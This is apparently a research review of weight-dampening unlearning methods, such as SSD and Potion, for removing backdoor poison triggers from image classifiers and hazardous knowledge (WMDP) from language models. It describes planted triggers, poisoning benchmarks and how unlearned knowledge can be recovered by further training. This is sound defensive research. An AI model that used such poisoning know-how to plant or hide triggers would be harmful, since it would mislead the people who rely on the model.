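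PTN search then chooses α. The obvious approach would be to watch accuracy on the training data and stop when it falls, but that signal is misleading here. When the trigger stops working, the model begins to give hidden poisoned images their true labels, and this counts as a loss of accuracy because the recorded labels are false. PTN search uses the known poison instead:

1. Measure how often the model gives the known poisoned images their recorded labels.
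2. Set s to 25 times the known poison's share of the training data.
3. Calculate the percentile p = 100 − log(1 + 100 · s), as in Adaptive SSD, and dampen the weights above it.
4. If accuracy on the known poison is still above 20% of its starting value, multiply s by 1.1 and try again from the original model.

With 100 known poisoned images out of 50,000, s starts at 0.05, and the search first dampens the top 1.8% of weights, if the logarithm is natural. After 30 steps it would dampen the top 4.5%. The importances need calculating only once, so each step takes little compute. On CIFAR-10 the procedure took about 11 seconds on average, compared with 141 for retraining.

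The search stops at 20% because some poisoned images, about one in ten when there are ten classes, already belong to the attacker's chosen class. A perfectly repaired model would still give them that label, so pushing accuracy to zero would mean damaging the model until it got those images wrong. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that this explains some of SSD's worst drops in the earlier study.

### Results on the poison benchmark

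Goel and colleagues' benchmark uses ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a larger network, WideResNet-28x10, on CIFAR-100. The trigger, a patch of white pixels, redirects images to the first class. The benchmark poisons 100, 500 or 1,000 training images, and the owner knows between 10% and 100% of them. Schoepf and colleagues added a harder test in which the owner knows only one poisoned image. "Poison healed" measures how often the model gives triggered test images their true labels, relative to a model trained with all the poison removed.

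| Method | Poison healed | Change in accuracy (points) | Poison healed, one known example | Change in accuracy, one known example (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potion (XLF with PTN search) | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% | −1.3 |
| LFSSD with PTN search | 92.5% | −2.6 | 60.6% | −5.9 |
| SSD with PTN search | 87.5% | −3.8 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| SSD, tuned by Goel and colleagues | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
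| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | 0.0 | 19.5% | +0.1 |
| No treatment | 18.2% | 0.0 | 18.2% | 0.0 |

Both parts of Potion help. PTN search alone improves SSD on both measures, and replacing LFSSD's importances with XLF's cuts the remaining damage by almost half. The gain from XLF is clearest on the smaller network. On WideResNet, it performs about as well as LFSSD, perhaps because a network with more spare weights keeps the trigger more separate.

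Once the owner has found all the poisoned data, retraining heals 99.99% of the poison, compared with 94.5% for Potion. Schoepf and colleagues regard the remaining gap as a safety problem because a dangerous trigger that still works occasionally can do serious harm.

They also tried other triggers on a ViT without changing Potion's settings. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Potion healed 97.3% of the poison from a fixed patch and 97.7% from a patch that moved between corners. It healed only 80.8% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image, which is harder to separate from the picture. On the full thousand-class ImageNet, the figure for the fixed patch fell to 70.8%. No method removed the moving patch when the owner had only one example of it.

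All of these models are image classifiers, and the researchers planted the triggers themselves. They therefore knew that each model had a trigger and that every image in the forget set was poisoned, whereas in practice a model's owner would first have to discover both.

### Where Potion breaks down

Schoepf later tested Potion on other kinds of corrupted data during an internship at Google DeepMind. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) sorts the problems by how much of the corruption the owner has found and how regular it is. A planted trigger is highly regular because every poisoned image shares a pattern. Random wrong labels have no pattern, so a network has to memorise each one separately. Swapping labels between two classes falls in between.

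Potion did well on triggers and failed on the less regular corruptions. Averaged over all three kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, it gave 49.4% of the corrupted images their correct labels and left accuracy on clean test images at 53.1%. Without unlearning, the figures were 35.3% and 89.9%. Schoepf and colleagues attribute the failure to Potion's assumption that the unwanted data occupy a small, concentrated set of weights. Random mistakes are spread across the network, so Potion keeps dampening weights without finding such a set.

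Their replacement, REM, adds new neurons to the trained network. It first removes the known corruption from the original weights, then repairs the network by training on all the data. In this step, the known corrupted examples share one path through the new neurons, which encourages the network to store the corruption there. REM then discards the new neurons. It averaged 81.2% on the corrupted images and 90.5% on clean ones, but it lacks SSD's main convenience because it needs further training on the full dataset.

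Potion's performance also depends on the amount of poison. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) tested it on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, using newly made images containing the trigger instead of the original poisoned images. With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the highest share in Goel and colleagues' benchmark, the model kept 98.4% accuracy and the trigger succeeded less than 1% of the time. With 10% or 20% poisoned, accuracy fell to about 10%, equivalent to random guessing among ten classes.

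The ceiling on importance ratios may be part of the reason. With a tenth of the data poisoned, even a weight used only for the trigger has a ratio of about 10, compared with 50 at 2%. Many useful weights could have ratios that high by chance, and Potion would dampen them along with the trigger's weights. But the comparison may not be entirely fair, because Mozafari and colleagues describe Potion as needing only a forget set, while the published algorithm also needs importances from the full training data.

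Their own method, CUTS, trains the poisoned model further on the triggered images, which strengthens the trigger, and records how the weights change. It then moves the original weights in the opposite direction until the trigger almost stops working. On a score that combines accuracy with resistance to the trigger, CUTS averaged 90.3 and Potion 54.5 across the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests.

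## What weight dampening can and cannot do about harmful knowledge

Judging by Potion's failure on random label errors, all the dampening methods probably work only when the unwanted information sits in a small set of weights that little else depends on. Whether harmful knowledge in a language model is stored that way depends on what the model's owner wants to remove.

### Examples, triggers and capabilities

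SSD was built to remove the trace of particular training examples, such as one person's photographs. In that case the forget set contains everything to be removed, and a model retrained without it is the standard for success. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, call privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning, because it concerns specific, identifiable data points. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still includes SSD among the methods for removing a single record, with α = 10 and λ = 1, the same settings as in the CIFAR experiments.

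A planted behaviour, such as a poison trigger, is harder to remove because the forget set may be incomplete, although Potion's results show that a few examples can be enough.

A capability, such as helping someone make a weapon, has no complete forget set. In the comments on scasper's *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), a research agenda posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader called aog noted that a model might learn to advise on biological weapons from ordinary biology textbooks in which each page would be harmless. If the danger did come from identifiable documents, aog added, the developer could perhaps leave them out of the training data. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that some abilities, such as GPT-4's coding, don't reduce to a list of facts.

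Unlearning is usually judged by how closely the result matches a model retrained without the unwanted data. But a model retrained without every document flagged as dangerous might still have the dangerous capability, so a close match would be weak evidence that the capability is gone. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a model that has lost a chemical synthesis route may reconstruct it by combining harmless chemistry it retains. They also warn that a model that has lost knowledge of a type of security flaw may fail to recognise it or avoid it when writing code.

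### Which weights the rule spares

SSD selects a weight when its importance to the forget set is more than α times its importance to the full dataset. A little algebra shows what that means for weights with more than one use. Write p for the forget set's share of the data, and F_f and F_r for the weight's importance to the forget set and the retain set. The overall importance is p · F_f + (1 − p) · F_r, so as long as αp is below 1, SSD selects the weight only if

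F_f / F_r > α(1 − p) / (1 − αp).

With α = 10 and a forget set that is 1% of the data, the right-hand side is 11. SSD does not dampen a weight if it is at least one eleventh as important to the retained data as to the forget set.

Foster and colleagues designed SSD to spare weights that also matter for other data, because they wanted to delete Jane Smith without deleting the ability to recognise people. This is a serious limit for removing harmful knowledge. A weight that helps a model understand how viruses replicate will matter for texts about vaccines as well as texts about weapons, so SSD will spare it. Lowering α allows SSD to dampen such weights, but this weakens both uses.

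Language models do seem to share weights in this way. Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in the progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, found that when they made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, it also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. They suspect the model was mostly forgetting how to understand the word "capital" in that context.

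Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, give a way to measure this entanglement. For linear regression they define a matrix

K_rf = X_r · H_r⁻¹ · X_fᵀ,

where X_r and X_f hold the retained and forgotten examples, and H_r describes how sharply the loss on the retained data curves in each direction. Large entries mean that changes aimed at the forget set will carry over into the model's answers on the retain set. The result is exact only for linear models and approximate for neural networks, and it concerns methods that train against the forget set, not dampening. But an owner could use an estimate of K_rf to judge, before editing anything, whether a body of knowledge can be separated from the rest.

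A related weakness is that SSD measures the importance of each weight separately. The full Fisher information matrix records how pairs of weights act together, but *SUV* (2025), on removing copyrighted text from language models, explains that storing it takes memory proportional to the square of the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that would be about 49 billion billion numbers. SSD keeps only the diagonal, so it might miss a capability that depends on an unusual combination of individually ordinary weights.

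### Tests on language models

The direct evidence comes mainly from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The version published at the machine learning conference ICML has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, and the researchers removed any that experts considered too sensitive to publish.

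Li and colleagues compared SSD with their own method, CUT, on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They adapted SSD to text by replacing the image classifier's loss with log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The forget sets were biology papers and GitHub documents on the same topics as the questions. Nobody knew which documents had taught Zephyr the answers, so these texts were a sample of the subject and not a list of training examples. The first release of the paper gives these scores:

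| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| After SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.48 |
| After SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.09 |
| After CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |

Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests. Of the points the model scored above that level, SSD removed about a quarter in biology, which the edit targeted, and half in cybersecurity, but it also removed half in general knowledge.

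The choice of threshold, α, may explain some of this. Li and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 5, while Foster and colleagues had used 5 to 50 for images. At a threshold of 1 or below, SSD dampens weights that general text needs just as much as the hazardous text does. Li and colleagues chose their range after manual exploration, which suggests that higher thresholds did too little.

In a later test, SSD barely lowered a model's score on the WMDP biology questions when it had to leave general ability intact. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) applied SSD to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights. The test used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly with the options in every possible order, so it started at 100%. For each method, the paper reported the settings that lowered the biology score most while keeping at least 99% of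 the general knowledge score. SSD lowered the biology score to 99.44%, a drop of about three questions out of 522.

Other methods that edit weights did poorly too. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, also got down to only 99.44%, and SCRUB got down to 94.97%. RMU, a simplified form of CUT, did much better at 50.00%. So SSD's result partly reflects how strict the requirement was, although RMU met it and still changed the model's answers a great deal. Neither comparison included LFSSD, Adaptive SSD or XLF. Those variants might do better, but they use the same kind of ratio and would also tend to spare shared weights.

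Muhamed and colleagues' own method, which reduced the score to 29.64%, resembles SSD. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and picks the features that are much more important to the forget set than to the retain set. It measures importance by a feature's average squared activation, which they relate mathematically to Fisher information. Unlike SSD, the method leaves the model's weights unchanged and suppresses the chosen features only when a prompt activates enough of them, so ordinary prompts are unaffected. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without this suppression, so the method blocks access to knowledge rather than removing it.

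### Why a low score does not show removal

CUT reduced Zephyr's cybersecurity score to chance. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of models after unlearning, and these recovered the right answers only slightly better than guessing. This suggested that the knowledge was gone, but when they unlearned cybersecurity from Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr is based on, and then trained it further on the cybersecurity texts, its score recovered. They did not design CUT to withstand this, because a company that keeps its weights private can control any further training. They accept that someone could easily put the information back into a model with public weights.

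Li and colleagues later found that CUT worked by increasing the size of the model's internal activations on hazardous text, and that the direction it pushed them in hardly mattered. RMU therefore pushes the activations towards a random vector. It edits only three layers, and they concede that it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

A model that recovers knowledge after retraining on the forgotten texts may have kept that knowledge or learned it again from the texts. Barez and colleagues cite stronger evidence from studies in which hazardous knowledge returned after a small amount of further training on harmless, unrelated data. Such data can't have supplied the missing facts, so the model must have kept them in some form. Their explanation is that fine-tuning and simple weight edits usually mask a capability and leave most of the underlying mechanism in place.

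SSD shrinks weights almost to nothing instead of training the model to behave differently. The image experiments give little evidence that this is more permanent, since much of a class that SSD had removed came back in Muizz and colleagues' tests. In the language-model work, Li and colleagues ran their relearning test on their own method, not on SSD.

An unlearned model can match a retrained model's loss on the forgotten data and still give different answers, because many different patterns of answers can produce the same average loss. Zhao and colleagues removed a class from small networks trained on handwritten digits and tuned several methods until each had the same loss on that class as a retrained model. The networks' answers still differed from one another's and from the retrained model's.

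Multiple-choice questions add their own uncertainty, because they test whether a model can pick out a fact, while a person planning an attack would want help over many steps. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety". More encouragingly, they held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and RMU lowered accuracy on these by about as much as on the public ones. So unlearning from a sample of texts can affect related knowledge that the sample didn't spell out. Removing a capability requires this wider effect, but it also damages other knowledge. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove international and professional law from Zephyr, the model's score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

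### More selective edits

Sondej and colleagues argue that unlearning fails to last because it damages too much of the model. If a model loses a dangerous fact only because it has lost a general concept that the fact depends on, training on anything that restores the concept will also restore the fact. After several months of small experiments, they concluded that it is better to avoid damage than to repair it afterwards.

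Their technique, Disruption Masking, compares two gradients for each weight. Let g_i be the gradient of the unlearning loss, which falls as the model forgets, and r_i the gradient of the loss on retained data. The basic update is

Δθ_i = −η · g_i if g_i and r_i have the same sign, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, every change that the mask allows makes the model forget and also improves it slightly on the retained data.

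SSD cannot make this distinction because it squares its gradients, which discards their signs. The squared gradients show that a weight matters to both kinds of text, but not whether some change to it would worsen the model's performance on one and improve it on the other. Disruption Masking can therefore edit some of the shared weights that SSD must leave unchanged. This may be its main advantage for harmful knowledge, though it requires repeated training steps, while SSD needs only one edit.

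The technique outperformed TAR, the best earlier method they tested, by 40% when combined with training that repeatedly brings the hidden capability back so that unlearning can continue. They list removing weights according to importance and allowing only changes that shrink weights among the methods that were not robust to relearning. SSD does both, although they don't say they tested SSD itself. They did find that removing individual weights worked much better than removing whole neurons.

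In the discussion below the post, one of them reported that a newer version had lowered WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28% with very little loss on general text. The result held up well against further training on facts that reveal little about the removed ones. A commenter was less convinced by the earlier experiments, because in one comparison the loss on retained data had risen enough to make the model far less useful. The commenter also doubted that methods trained to resist particular attacks would resist unfamiliar ones.

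Other recent methods are selective in different ways. *SIMU* (2025) updates only the neurons that contribute most to the forget set. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) focus on particular words, giving more weight to points in a text where the model's next-word prediction is uncertain. These points tend to carry the information, while predictable words mostly provide sentence structure. They report more effective forgetting and less damage than earlier word-level methods. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) trains a model to withhold the sensitive part of an answer while keeping the rest fluent and relevant, and reports that this still works under adversarial questions and over several turns of conversation. That may be enough for privacy, but it is weaker evidence that dangerous capabilities have been removed, because a model can learn to withhold information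 it still contains.

### Distillation and filtering

Distillation trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the first. If the first model has been edited to suppress some knowledge, and its outputs don't reveal that knowledge, the second has little opportunity to learn it. Sondej and colleagues cite recent evidence that distilling a model after unlearning makes it more resistant to relearning. Distillation takes nearly as much compute as the retraining that SSD was designed to avoid, though a developer who already planned to distil a smaller model would need little extra. The second model also learns the errors that unlearning introduced in the first, so an SSD edit like the one on Zephyr would make a poor starting point.

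Filtering removes dangerous texts before training begins, and it currently has the best evidence of lasting effect. In experiments, language models that never trained on texts about biological threats remained resistant through up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training on that subject. This makes sense because a model that never learned the material has no hidden knowledge of it to recover.

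Filtering training data also has limits. It can't help once a model has been trained, and developers have to know in advance what to exclude. It can't prevent a model from piecing together a capability from ordinary textbooks unless developers exclude those too. It also doesn't stop someone from putting the missing information in a prompt.

### Generating models that lack a class

Foster also coauthored *Learning to Forget using Hypernetworks* (Lara Rangel, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), which proposes preparing for unlearning before anyone requests it. Another coauthor, David Krueger, also worked on the *Open Problems* paper. A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The one in this paper, HyperForget, takes a target loss for each class and generates a classifier to match. Asking for a high loss on the digit 2 and a low loss on the other digits should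 produce a classifier that can't recognise 2s.

The researchers built two versions using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. One version modifies an existing set of weights, and the other generates weights from the target losses alone. To train both versions for all ten digits, they saved 3.7 million snapshots of small classifiers at different stages of training. Each classifier had seven hidden units.

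Every classifier in the reported results scored zero on the digits it was meant to forget. With the digit 2 removed, the first version kept 90.7% accuracy on the other digits and the second kept 73.7%, compared with 91.9% for a retrained classifier. With five digits removed, both versions came within about 1.5 points of retraining. These figures somewhat overstate how well a typical generated classifier does, because the researchers generated many and kept those that forgot most and retained most. A single hypernetwork could serve all the forget sets, whereas retraining had to start again for each one.

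The hypernetwork still contains what the classifiers have lost. Lara Rangel and colleagues say this makes the method unsuitable for strict privacy, and the same problem would arise with dangerous knowledge. A company might keep the hypernetwork private and release only the generated models, but that would restrict access to the knowledge without erasing it. The researchers also say their experiments don't show whether the method could scale, and a language model has billions of weights.

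### What Foster and his coauthors claim

Foster's papers claim less than a reader interested in AI safety might hope. Foster and colleagues limit their claims for JiT to classifiers, and say that its lack of a guarantee may rule it out in especially sensitive areas. SSD also lacks a guarantee. The hypernetwork paper says that methods applied after training "may not always fully remove data influence", and cites the JiT paper, among others, for this.

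Foster and colleagues also warn that poor use of JiT could lead an organisation to believe it has removed the influence of someone's data when it hasn't. They were writing about privacy, where the mistake would harm the person who asked for deletion. With dangerous knowledge, the mistake could affect many more people, because a developer might release a model's weights based on a test score and be unable to recall them.
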